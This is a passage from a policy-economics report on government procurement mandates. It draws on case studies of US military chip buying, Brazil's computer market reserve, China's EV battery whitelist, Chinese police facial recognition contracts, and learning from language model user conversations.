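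Chip companies could be reluctant to do military work because they depended less and less on government sales. The federal share of all American semiconductor sales, including single transistors, fell from 48% in 1960 to 6% in 1973. In 1979 the Defense Department started its own programme to develop very fast military chips, but Intel refused to take part from the beginning. By 1988 the programme's cost had grown from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion.

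The buyer had the leverage to enforce the Apollo requirements for only a short time. This leverage depended on the buyer being almost the only customer and on more than one company being able to make the part. A government that mandates domestic AI may also be its supplier's main customer, but it cannot drop that supplier if it has no other.

### Private invention and civilian demand

The government did not invent the integrated circuits it bought. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defence-sponsored projects. Kilby worked without government funding. The armed forces were paying for other ways to shrink electronics, such as the Army's "micromodules", which received 26 million dollars, and the integrated circuit fitted none of their programmes. Officials did much better as customers than as sponsors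 of research. They knew precisely what a part had to do, and they switched to integrated circuits once someone else had made them.

But Slomovic also reports that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when Kilby developed the circuit. If so, the prospect of government sales attracted the private money that paid for the research, and the revenue channel was operating before the first sale.

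Civilian demand is a more plausible cause of the later fall in prices. In May 1964 the magazine *Electronics* ran the headline "Integrated Circuit: Is Price War On?", which RF Cafe's *Electronics Newsletter* reproduces. The library abstract of BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) links rising sales and falling prices to commercial uses. It also mentions a $16 million order from a division of North American Aviation, the parent company of Autonetics. That order was worth a fifth of the industry's sales that year.

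Tilton's figures suggest that government purchases gave the industry a head start of about 18 months. By the end of 1964 the industry had sold circuits worth 61 million dollars in total, a sum that sales to private customers alone did not reach until the middle of 1966. This estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because chips were cheaper in 1966, so private buyers caught up sooner in number of chips than in dollars. But government orders had probably helped to lower those prices, and without those orders private buyers might have taken longer to catch up.

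Economists long quoted a learning rate of 28% for integrated circuits, which Irwin and Klenow traced to a comparison of yearly prices with cumulative output between 1964 and 1975. The comparison controlled for nothing else, apparently left out foreign production, and lumped different products together. It therefore can't establish how much of the fall in prices came from production experience. Research and the time trend could account for much of the fall, as they did in the wartime factories.

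### Learning that crosses borders

Irwin and Klenow had much better data for memory chips, though they lacked the companies' costs. They inferred these from prices and market shares, using a standard model in which a company with a larger share charges a larger markup. In their main case, a company with 20% of the market has costs about 11% below the price. They then estimated how much each source of output adds to a company's experience. The averages across generations of chips give

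$$E = Q_{\text{own}} + 0.28\,Q_{\text{home}} + 0.32\,Q_{\text{abroad}}$$

where $Q_{\text{own}}$ is the company's own cumulative output, $Q_{\text{home}}$ that of its domestic rivals and $Q_{\text{abroad}}$ that of foreign companies. A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a rival, and the rival's nationality made no clear difference. Japanese companies did not learn systematically faster than others, despite a common belief at the time that they did.

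When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only slightly, to 18%. The rates for individual generations changed more, falling from 18% to about 1% for one-megabit chips and rising from 19% to 32% for four-megabit chips. The spillover estimates may also be too high because they come from a simplified version of the model. And the model cannot separate knowledge that leaked out from knowledge that companies bought, for instance through joint ventures or by hiring each other's engineers.

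*Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998), a later study of another type of memory chip, supports the main result. Gruber found that companies learned mostly from their own output but also from rivals, and that it did not seem to matter much whether those rivals were domestic or foreign. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, Gruber found that learning carried over widely from one generation to the next, which matters for mandates.

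Goldberg and colleagues give foreign output a seventh of the weight of a foundry's own, based on evidence that late entrants start out charging less than the pioneers did. When Chinese foundries began making 90-nanometre chips, for example, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had at the start, and their prices then fell more slowly. The researchers cannot rule out that Chinese subsidies for early production explain this, but late entrants from several other countries followed the same pattern with another group of chips.

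They also tried to measure subsidies by estimating how much cheaper production was in each country than in Taiwan, after allowing for wages, quality and technology. The gap was 6.3% for China, 6.8% for Japan, 6.6% for South Korea and 4.3% for the United States. These figures would also include the effects of anything the model left out, so they are not direct measurements of state aid. Still, they don't indicate that China's production subsidies were unusually large or unusually effective at lowering costs.

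If learning crosses borders, a country with a mandate keeps only part of the benefit it pays for. The domestic chip maker in the first section has a cumulative output of 5 million chips with a mandate and 3 million without one. If it has a single foreign rival that has made 10 million, then with a 20% learning rate and Irwin and Klenow's weights, the mandate makes the domestic chip about 9% cheaper and the rival's chip about 2% cheaper. A rival that sells five times as many chips at a similar price would save about as much money in total as the domestic maker. With Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, the two reductions are about 12.5% and 1%, so the country with the mandate keeps much more of the benefit.

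The American military required its contractors to share technology, and American companies licensed much of what they knew to Japan during the 1960s and 1970s. By the 1980s, Japanese companies had displaced them as the leading makers of memory chips. This shared knowledge was only part of the cause, because government-backed research in Japan also contributed. China now mandates domestic AI chips, partly because export controls keep the best foreign ones out of reach. A country in this position may pass on less of what its own factories learn, but it also loses access to foreign experience.

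## Brazilian computers and Chinese car batteries

Unlike the American arms and space programmes, the Brazilian and Chinese policies pushed buyers towards domestic products while foreign firms were selling better or cheaper ones. From 1977 until the early 1990s, Brazil reserved its small-computer market for national firms. From January 2016 to June 2019, China subsidised electric cars only if their batteries came from makers on an approved list, all of them Chinese. Both industries improved quickly, but only the battery makers caught up with their foreign rivals.

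### Brazil's market reserve

Brazil's military government wanted technological autonomy, so it excluded foreign companies almost completely from the computer industry. IBM and Burroughs could still make large mainframe computers in Brazil, but not microcomputers, the desktop machines that became personal computers. The government gradually extended this restriction to many other data-processing devices and their parts. Computer makers also had to buy Brazilian components, and the few firms that made transistors, capacitors and picture tubes charged two to five times the world price.

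In *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995), Luzio and Greenstein studied how the industry performed under these rules. According to their 1993 working paper, large companies and public bodies had to obey the rules because they were easy targets for enforcement raids. Individuals bought smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65% of the personal computer market in 1991. The legal manufacturers didn't export, so they sold almost entirely to customers who had no alternative.

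Those manufacturers specialised in reverse-engineered clones of American designs. Ten firms supplied about 80% of legal sales. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* called Brazil one of the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers, a surprising feat for a country that many people saw as part of the Third World. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits the policy with drawing Brazilian banks and industrial groups into computing, building up local technical ability and limiting the influence of foreign firms for more than a decade. Those were real achievements by the government's own standard of autonomy, but they don't show whether users got good computers.

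### Fast progress, several years behind

Computers change too much from year to year for a simple comparison of prices. If a new model costs the same as last year's but has twice the memory, it is really cheaper. Luzio and Greenstein dealt with this by hedonic regression, a method that estimates how much buyers pay for each feature. They collected 2,461 prices of 513 Brazilian models from lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* printed between October 1984 and July 1992, and fitted an equation of this form:

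$$\ln P_{it} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k X_{ik} + \gamma_t + \delta_{\text{age}} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the price of model $i$ in quarter $t$, the $X_{ik}$ are its features, such as memory, disk size and type of processor, and $\delta_{\text{age}}$ adjusts for how long the model has been on sale. The term $\gamma_t$ tracks the price of an unchanged machine over time. The estimated coefficient on the logarithm of memory is 0.361, so an otherwise identical machine with twice the memory cost about 28% more. If a model's memory doubled and its price stayed the same, its quality-adjusted price therefore fell by about 22%.

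The Luzio and Greenstein working paper gives the average fall in quality-adjusted prices per quarter, in dollars and in Brazilian currency after inflation.

| Period | In dollars | In Brazilian currency |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1990 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| After 1990 | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| Whole period | 8.0% | 7.5% |

A fall of 6.6% a quarter is about 24% a year, which would be very fast in most industries, but American computers were improving too. Brazilian machines of 1985 offered about the same value for money as American ones of mid-1981, and by 1990 Brazilian machines were more than five years behind. In the published article, Luzio and Greenstein put the usual lag at three to five years and conclude that Brazil advanced rapidly but more slowly than its potential competitors. If two products get cheaper by the same percentage each year, the one that starts three years behind stays three years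 behind, and a government that looks only at its own industry's progress can miss the gap.

The size of the price gap is less certain than the lag. The working paper's introduction puts Brazilian prices 70 to 100% above world prices, but its table shows American machines costing 53% as much as equivalent Brazilian ones in 1984 and 79% as much in 1988, which would make the Brazilian machine only 27% more expensive in 1988. One reason for the uncertainty is that the Brazilian government twice froze the official exchange rate, which distorts any comparison in dollars.

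The falling prices also do not measure learning by doing, because Luzio and Greenstein had no data on costs or on each firm's cumulative output. The firms copied computers built around American Intel chips, so some of the progress probably came from abroad despite the reserve.

### What Brazilian users paid

To estimate the cost to buyers, Luzio and Greenstein asked how much they would have gained from being able to buy at American prices. Their figures follow this formula:

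$$\text{loss} = k\,PQ\left(1 + \frac{k\,\varepsilon}{2}\right)$$

$PQ$ is what buyers spent on legal Brazilian machines, and $k$ is the fraction by which imports would have been cheaper. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and the estimate uses a value of 1.5 from American data. In 1984 buyers spent 126.5 million dollars and $k$ was 0.466, so they would have saved 59 million dollars on the machines they bought anyway. The second term adds about a third to this for the extra computers buyers would have bought at the lower price, which brings the total to just under 80 million dollars.

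The working paper's estimated losses for 1984 to 1988 total $716 million, a third of all spending on legal machines. The published article lowers the estimate to nearly 20% of spending, which is the safer figure to use, but it leaves out the harm to businesses that had to work with outdated machines. By the end of the 1980s, many Brazilians saw the laws as an obstacle to exporters, such as car makers who needed computer-controlled machine tools. Not all of the buyers' losses were losses to Brazil, since some went to the manufacturers as profit.

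Fernando Collor became president in 1990, having promised to dismantle the reserve by the end of 1992. Manufacturers cut prices and shut down inefficient product lines before foreign competitors had fully arrived, and the lag shrank to about four years. This suggests they could have done better earlier but had little reason to. In Brazilian currency, though, the rate at which prices fell rose from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter, a much smaller change than in dollars. Some of the price cutting may also have been distress selling, because buyers were putting off purchases until imports became easier.

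Several firms went into steep decline. Within a few years, many of the engineers whose technical ability Beck credits to the policy had lost their jobs, and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinational companies. The reserve therefore failed Mill's test, which requires an infant industry to survive after its protection ends.

### China's approved battery list

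China put a condition on its electric car subsidies instead of banning foreign batteries. The national subsidies were among the most generous in the world. At their height, national and local subsidies together paid about 30% of the price of an average model. From January 2016, a car qualified only if its battery came from an approved maker. Anyone could still sell a car with a South Korean battery, but the car had to compete against subsidised rivals. The share of electric models sold in China that had Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019.

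Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated what this did to battery costs. They had yearly sales of electric cars in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering about 95% of the world market, along with the maker of the battery in each model and the subsidies each country paid. They did not have the cost of the batteries, which is a trade secret, so they worked backwards from the price of the car:

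$$p = c_{\text{battery}} + c_{\text{rest of car}} + m_{\text{battery maker}} + m_{\text{car maker}}$$

The two $m$ terms are profit margins. One is the car maker's margin, which depends on how sharply the car's sales respond to its price. The other comes from a model of bargaining between car makers and battery makers. The car's features determine the estimated cost of everything except the battery. The resulting costs match industry reports reasonably well, but they depend on the model.

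To guard against reverse causality, Barwick and colleagues used only the part of each maker's experience that they could predict from government policy. A firm whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency, and the Chinese list had a similar effect for some firms.

Barwick and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 13% when they treated experience as the only reason battery costs fell over time. The estimate dropped to about 9% when they allowed for a time trend, and to 7.5% when they also allowed for factory size and experience in assembling cars. Industry studies that don't separate these causes had reported rates of 20 to 28%. Adding each firm's patents to the regression hardly changed the estimate, so experience on the factory floor seems to have lowered costs independently of formal research.

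A revised version of the paper by Barwick and colleagues raises the learning rate to 9.2%. The first version attributes 35.5% of the fall in battery costs to experience in making batteries and 39.9% to industry-wide technical progress. The revised figures are 42% and 34%, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI. Both factors explain a large part of the fall in each version, but the revision reverses their order.

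Little of this knowledge seems to have spread between firms. A battery made by a domestic rival gave a firm only 4.4% as much experience as one it made itself, compared with 28% for the memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied. The 4.4% estimate is imprecise, and Barwick and colleagues could not measure learning across national borders, because the world's total experience rose too steadily.

### What the list added

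In 2014, the experience of the leading Chinese makers implied an average cost of 750 dollars per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, compared with 650 for the leading South Korean makers and 550 for the Japanese. The Chinese firms caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020. China's battery makers would have grown even without the list, because the country had become the world's largest market for electric cars in 2015, before the list took effect, so the list can't be credited with all of this progress.

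To find the list's additional effect, Barwick and colleagues simulated the market with and without it while keeping the subsidies. The list raised the sales of Chinese battery makers by 24% between 2016 and 2020 and lowered those of other makers by 14%. If cumulative output changed by the same percentages, a learning rate of 7.5% would make Chinese batteries about 2.4% cheaper and foreign ones 1.7% more expensive. At a rate of 9.2%, Chinese batteries would be about 3% cheaper. These effects are small compared with a gap of 200 dollars per kilowatt-hour, which suggests that the growth of the whole market did much more to close it. The effect was larger for the two main beneficiaries, CATL and BYD, because the list concentrated sales among them. At the lower learning rate, a firm whose cumulative output doubled because of the list would have cut its costs by 7.5%.

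According to the first version of the study, the list raised Chinese battery makers' profits by 3.17 billion dollars and cost Chinese consumers 0.80 billion through higher car prices. Chinese car makers lost profits in 2016 and 2017, when some had to switch from cheaper foreign batteries, then gained from 2018 as domestic batteries improved. Their profits rose slightly over the whole period. Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada together lost 5.88 billion dollars, or 7.64 billion in the revised version. Japanese and Korean battery makers sold less and learned more slowly, which made electric cars more expensive for their customers in Europe and America.

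So the list left China better off, but others lost more than Chinese battery makers gained in profits. Its timing also mattered. When Barwick and colleagues simulated the same list from 2021 to 2024, China lost overall. By then a battery cost less than 200 dollars per kilowatt-hour, so another doubling of experience would save at most 15 dollars per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 56 dollars when Chinese batteries cost 750. The foreign leaders would also have been much further ahead. The simulation keeps subsidy rates and market structure as they were in 2020, so the size of China's loss is uncertain, but the shape of the learning curve implies that there would be one.

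The subsidies are a bigger issue than the list, and economists disagree about their value. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China's 22.3 billion dollars of subsidies produced net benefits of 32.3 billion dollars worldwide, nearly 93% of them in China. Wang and Xing (2025), in *Subsidizing Industry Growth in a Market with Lemons*, estimate almost no net benefit, with 55.7 billion yuan of benefits for 56.7 billion of spending. The studies cover different years and markets, and Wang and Xing also count the damage done by bad cars, which Barwick and colleagues leave out.

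### Subsidies that attracted bad cars

The government paid more for cars that could travel further on one charge. Wang and Xing give the national rates for battery-only cars, in yuan:

| Driving range | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 149 km | 25,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 150 to 199 km | 45,000 | 36,000 | 15,000 |
| 200 to 249 km | 45,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| 250 to 299 km | 55,000 | 44,000 | 34,000 |
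| 300 to 399 km | 55,000 | 44,000 | 45,000 |
| 400 km or more | 55,000 | 44,000 | 50,000 |

A car's range is easier to measure than how safely it was assembled. Wang and Xing used more than 32,000 reviews of electric cars and about 6,200 complaints to identify nine makers of "lemons", cars with defects that buyers can't see when they choose. These firms used poor electronic systems or put batteries into platforms designed for petrol cars, which could leave the battery badly placed or cooled. Their cars were more likely to break down or catch fire. According to the model, 57% of the lemon makers that entered the market would have stayed out without the subsidy. The subsidy made cheap cars very cheap and attracted customers who were especially sensitive to price.

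This also hurt other firms. Wang and Xing collected 35 reported fires between 2015 and 2018 and compared sales in the cities where they happened with sales elsewhere. After a fire, uninvolved makers sold about 10% fewer electric cars in that city for at least three months. When the model accounts for firms' decisions to enter the market, the harm to the industry's reputation cancels 10.8% of the subsidy's benefits. Wang and Xing conclude that a 30% smaller subsidy would have done better, wasting less money and attracting fewer bad makers.

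An AI mandate that creates many sales at once carries the same risk, because a serious failure by one careless supplier could make people distrust the careful ones too.

### Did the subsidies cause fires?

The schedule for 2018 also encouraged makers to use batteries that gave cars a longer range. In 2016, cars received nothing extra for a range above 250 kilometres, but in 2018 a car with a range of 400 kilometres received 16,000 yuan more than one with a range of 250. CSIS's *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries* reports that the rules of 2017 and 2018 also rewarded energy density, the amount of energy a battery stores for its weight. Chinese makers responded by moving from lithium iron phosphate batteries to "ternary" ones, which contain nickel, manganese and cobalt. Ternary batteries store more energy but are less stable when they get hot.

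Fires then became a public issue. The Truth About Cars' *BEV Fires Encourage China to Get Serious About Battery Safety, Vehicle Monitoring* (2019) reports at least 40 fires involving electric and hybrid vehicles in 2018, and a recall of 130,000 vehicles that year. The Chinese car maker Nio recalled nearly 5,000 cars in 2019 after three caught fire because of battery problems, according to Sixth Tone.

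The sequence of events fits the idea that the government had paid for a more dangerous battery, and the subsidy plausibly contributed to the fires, but the evidence is circumstantial. Caixin's *EV Fires Caused by Fast-Charging Flaws, Chinese Scientist Says* (2019) reports that Ouyang Minggao, a battery scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, blamed fast charging for the fires in Tesla and Nio cars and thought the charging software was too simple to guarantee safety. The subsidy also doesn't explain the Tesla fires well, because Teslas mainly used batteries from the Japanese company Panasonic, which was not on the list, so those cars would not have qualified for the money. Wang and Xing point to poor assembly, and found no clear difference between the battery suppliers of lemon makers and those of other firms.

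There were also more electric cars that could catch fire. Wang and Xing's data contain about 1.6 million sales up to 2018, so 40 fires in a year would be roughly one for every 40,000 cars, though the count surely missed some fires. *China to Tighten EV Battery Rules to Reduce Fire and Explosion Risks* (Claims Journal, 2025) cites a 2024 report by Chinese state television that electric and hybrid cars caught fire less often than petrol cars. A convincing test would compare fire rates for the two kinds of battery in cars of similar age, quality and use.

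A range requirement can even improve safety. Wang and Xing find that makers of long-range cars tend to be better in ways that buyers can't see, so a stricter schedule would have kept out more bad cars. The 2018 rules may have removed some of the worst cars from the market while giving the remaining makers a reason to use less stable batteries, so the net effect could have been more fires or fewer.

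### Safety rules that came later

The government first responded to the fires by gathering more information about cars already on the road. It ordered safety inspections in June 2019 and told manufacturers to monitor their vehicles around the clock, warn the drivers of cars at risk and report to official monitoring platforms within a day. China already required car makers to send driving data to government-backed centres, and The Truth About Cars describes it as the only country to do so. These rules make learning by using a legal duty, since the data reach someone who can act on them even if the customer doesn't notice a fault and complain.

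Binding product rules took longer. The industry ministry had issued draft battery safety requirements in early 2018, and SMM's *China to require mandatory safety requirements for EV batteries* (2019) reported in July that they would soon become mandatory. By then the approved list had ended. Because some batteries would still catch fire, the 2020 standard required a warning at least five minutes before a fire or explosion so that people could get out.

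*电动汽车电池新国标7月落地，安全门槛再升级* (唐, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the stricter version in force since 1 July 2026, GB 38031-2025. In the test for whether overheating spreads through the battery, the battery must now not catch fire or explode at all, and smoke must not harm the passengers. The warning is still compulsory. The standard also adds an impact test on the underside of the battery and a test for cells that can charge from 20% to 80% within 15 minutes. Testers short-circuit such a cell after 300 fast charges, and it must not burn or explode. This fast-charging test addresses the fault Ouyang had warned about seven years earlier.

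Most large firms could already meet the new rule. In a ministry survey of 36 car and battery makers before the rule's publication, 78% already had the technology to prevent fires and explosions, and another 14% expected to have it in 2026 or 2027, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. *China mandates 'No fire, no explosion' safety rule for EV batteries* (Ngo, 2025) reports that manufacturers had over a year to prepare and that models approved under the old standard have until July 2027 to comply. The standard probably did more to force laggards to catch up than to push the leaders forward. It also applies to new batteries, and an expert quoted by 唐 warns that knocks, flooding and collisions can still make a battery dangerous once a car is in use.

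The no-fire rule came ten and a half years after the list began. Some of that wait was justified, because a rule that nobody could meet in 2016 would have stopped sales. But the government changed the subsidy schedule almost every year, and could have used it to pay for better safety test results as well as for range. That would have given makers a reason to work on fire prevention before it became compulsory.

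### Why only one industry caught up

The most obvious difference is scale. Brazil's legal manufacturers made 183,000 microcomputers in 1986, the best year in the official figures. If ten firms made about 80% of them, each produced fewer than 15,000 on average, spread over several models. Chinese battery makers served the world's largest electric car market, and their factories could make similar cells by the million. The Chinese makers also started closer to the leaders. In 2014 their costs were about 36% above Japanese makers' costs, while a Brazilian computer in 1984 cost 87% more than its American equivalent.

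Competition among domestic firms is a less convincing explanation for the difference. Brazil had plenty of computer makers, and the Chinese list concentrated sales in two firms, which helped them learn faster. The customers' options explain more. Chinese car makers had strong reasons to demand cheaper batteries because they were competing for drivers who could also choose a petrol car. Barwick and colleagues estimate that battery makers had only about a quarter of the bargaining power in price negotiations, although the list strengthened their position. A Brazilian bank or ministry had no legal alternative to a Brazilian computer. Brazil's rules on components also forced computer makers to pay inflated prices for parts.

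The leading Chinese battery makers had already caught up on cost by 2020, when only 11% of electric models outside China used Chinese batteries, up from near zero in 2016 and 4% in 2019. Exports, which are often given as the reason for East Asian success, therefore came late in this case. They did show that the batteries could win customers who were free to refuse them. Brazil's computer makers never faced that test, so officials had less evidence of how far behind the companies were.

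Duration may have mattered as much as scale. The Chinese list lasted three and a half years, and the government was reducing subsidies from 2017. It dropped the list after criticism from foreign governments and battery firms and opposition from car makers, though no country brought a formal case at the World Trade Organization. Brazil's reserve lasted about fifteen years, and the fastest improvement came once manufacturers believed it would end. Two cases can't show how much each difference contributed, but they give a reason to set the end date at the start, before the protected firms are large enough to fight it.

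## Facial recognition contracts with Chinese police

State purchases improved China's facial recognition software partly by supplying data, rather than through the production experience that helped Chinese battery makers. Police forces that bought the software also gave the seller access to video of people in the street. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) estimates how this access affected the companies' other products. It provides the best causal evidence so far on state purchasing and AI software.

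### From police cameras to shops

In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. To build such a system, a company needs police video, and possibly labelled photographs of named people, to train an algorithm that can, for example, follow a face from camera to camera. The company can then use the same data or algorithm to build a commercial product, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store. Even if the video has to stay with the police, the company may be able to keep the trained algorithm.

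Private companies had no close substitute for this footage. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

Beraja and colleagues describe a company's output of commercial software, $q_c$, and government software, $q_g$, as

$$q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c) \qquad q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)$$

Government data $d_g$, private data $d_p$ and shared tools $s$, such as software for managing large datasets, appear in both equations because a company can use them for both products. The staff and equipment terms, $n_c$ and $n_g$, each appear in only one, because an engineer working for the police is not working on the shop product. A police contract could therefore raise or lower commercial output. If private data were nearly as good as government data, access to police video might make no difference.

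### Matching firms, contracts and software

The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial recognition software. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 and found 28,023 that public security agencies, mainly the police, had awarded to these companies. They then collected the companies' software registrations, since Chinese firms must register new products and major upgrades with the industry ministry. To check these records, they compared them with the stock market prospectus of one large company, Megvii, and found all 103 releases it listed.

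To separate commercial from government software, the researchers labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions. The network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, so the counts for each type are rough.

Nobody outside the companies knew how much video each one received, so the researchers estimated it from the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had bought per resident. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had more cameras per resident than the median when it signed, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Density matters because a dense network films the same face many times, which makes the video better for training.

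### Three comparisons in one

A growing company releases more software every year, even without police contracts. The study therefore compares each company's output before and after its first police contract, adjusting for industry-wide changes over the same period. The resulting estimate still combines the effect of the data with the effects of everything else a police contract brings, including money and prestige. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers compare the increase in output after data-rich contracts with the increase after data-scarce ones, a method economists call a triple difference.

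The table shows the estimated number of additional products.

| Time since first police contract | Commercial, after a data-scarce contract | Commercial, extra if data-rich | Government, after a data-scarce contract | Government, extra if data-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, access to more data had added 1.9 commercial products (with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9), or 20.2% of what a company had released before its contract. It had also added 2.9 government software products, or 51.9%. So on balance, police work did not crowd out commercial work, and the data helped most with the kind of software the police were buying.

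Most of the gain in government software came in the third year, so a mandate that lasted only a year or two could miss much of it.

Data explain only about a quarter of the rise in commercial software after a data-rich contract, or 1.9 of the 7.7 additional products. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released many more products than before. Payment, experience and reputation may have caused some of that increase, but some may also have occurred because companies that are about to expand seek government contracts. The study is designed to isolate only the effect of the data, so it doesn't establish how much the purchase itself contributed.

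### Money, reputation and connections

The companies that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded than the others, and had already released more software. If they were also already growing faster, that growth would look like an effect of the cameras. Beraja and colleagues found no clear difference in output between the two groups in the two years before the contract, though they could have missed a gap of less than about one product. The result hardly changed when they adjusted for each company's age, funding and earlier output.

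Data-rich contracts might also have been worth more money, come from richer cities or involved different work. The researchers controlled for an index combining contract value, local income and the wording of the contract, and the results again changed little. To test whether reputation explained the effect, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. The market would learn little new about such a firm from its first contract, yet data-rich contracts still had a larger effect. Political connections did not seem to explain the result either, since it held when the researchers excluded Beijing and Shanghai and, separately, when they excluded contracts from a company's home province.

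The researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from bodies such as banks and schools, which have much less footage, and found a similar pattern. They argue that this supports their result because stronger companies often won the contracts with less data in this comparison, the reverse of the main one. This check is weaker than it looks, because in their summary table older and better-funded companies won the contracts with more data in both comparisons.

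More companies competed for data-rich contracts, and they asked for less money, which is consistent with their wanting the footage. If they were in effect accepting less money in exchange for data, a government could offer data as well as money and ask for safety testing in return. It would have this leverage even if it had excluded foreign suppliers, as long as several domestic ones were competing.

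### What the police wanted

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied why the police were buying facial recognition software. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 and matched these events to contracts. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of the software were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. The police also bought more cameras.

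A third cause, such as rapid local growth, could have driven both unrest and purchases. The researchers therefore used weather to predict unrest, since it affects whether people gather in a city on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, with a main estimate of about 0.38. That estimate depends on how the method divides the data, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

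The software appears to have reduced unrest. Some weather tends to bring on unrest, but this effect was a quarter smaller where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. The effect was about half as large where the police had built up both software and cameras. AI bought by other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible, rather than simply a more modern local government. The estimate for software alone is borderline in some versions of the test.

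Companies also released about 10 more products, a rise of 48.6%, within two years of winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. About half of these products were commercial. Beraja and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. Police suppliers released 9.8 more products than these companies, but the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant after controls for company size and contract value. The researchers consider these controls too strict, because payment is one way police demand could stimulate innovation. Even so, money may have mattered more here than in the comparison between data-rich and data-scarce contracts.

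The buyer's purpose also influenced what the companies made. After winning police contracts that followed unrest, they produced significantly more surveillance software for the government. Commercial output did not fall, either at these companies or at facial recognition firms without contracts. However, the study covers only facial recognition. Engineers and investors may have moved there from other fields, such as medical imaging, in which case the contracts redirected Chinese AI development more than they increased it.

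### A gain for the seller and a loss for the public

Some of the harm fell on people who might have protested and on everyone whose face was in the training data, none of whom were party to the contracts. An official who applied Bastable's cost-benefit test but counted only software releases and prices would miss this harm. Beraja's lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* lists the study of police data under "the Good" and *AI-tocracy* under "the Ugly", although both concern the same industry and largely the same contracts.

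Some of the harm may have spread abroad. Companies that supplied the police in prefectures with unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that had sold to other public bodies there. The difference is large for an industry in which very few companies exported, but it is based on few cases, since the researchers found only 176 export deals in total.

Safety requirements like those NASA set for Apollo would not have prevented any of this. NASA tested its chips to protect its own astronauts from computer failures. Protesters are at risk because the software recognises faces accurately, so more testing would increase the risk. To protect people other than the buyer, a procurement contract has to limit what the system may be used for, and a police force that buys software to control unrest has little reason to include such a limit.

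### How far the result reaches

Both studies count products, and a company can register many minor ones. The results held when the researchers counted only new products and major upgrades, and when they counted only software that recognises faces in video, which is harder than recognising them in still pictures. *AI-tocracy* notes that Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government test of accuracy, which shows the industry was good but does not link accuracy to police contracts. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as generally small inventions.

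Police forces and companies also entered these contracts voluntarily, and nobody had to give up a better foreign system. A general order to use domestic AI would cover many agencies with no particular need for it and little useful data. Results from prefectures with many cameras are a poor guide to how the order would affect those agencies, and results from prefectures with few cameras provide little evidence about cause and effect.

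Access to the data made the measured difference, and a government can sometimes provide that without buying anything. For example, open satellite maps have helped mining companies find gold. Police video is too sensitive to publish, so a contract may be the only practical way to share it, but some government data can be shared in other ways. Sharing data only with chosen suppliers can also keep new competitors out, a risk that Beraja and colleagues acknowledge.

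### Do language models learn as much from their users?

A language model in a government office produces a different kind of data: records of its conversations with users. Many people expect these records to matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a network effect in which more users generate more data for retraining, which gives large companies an advantage. If that effect is strong, a mandate to use domestic models could help those models catch up.

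Developers can certainly learn something from such records. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained small models on 14,000 real conversations. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how that changes the probability of each token in the answer it follows:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

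Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $o$ is the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes them rarer.

The gains were mostly modest. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) won 51.9% of comparisons on a test of general helpfulness, up from 49.3%, and its score on a test of knowledge rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. A smaller model improved by 8 points on helpfulness but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding problems. The answers in the training conversations came from OpenAI's older models, so a developer can learn from conversations that other companies' users have had. Police footage was valuable partly because facial recognition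 developers had no similar alternative.

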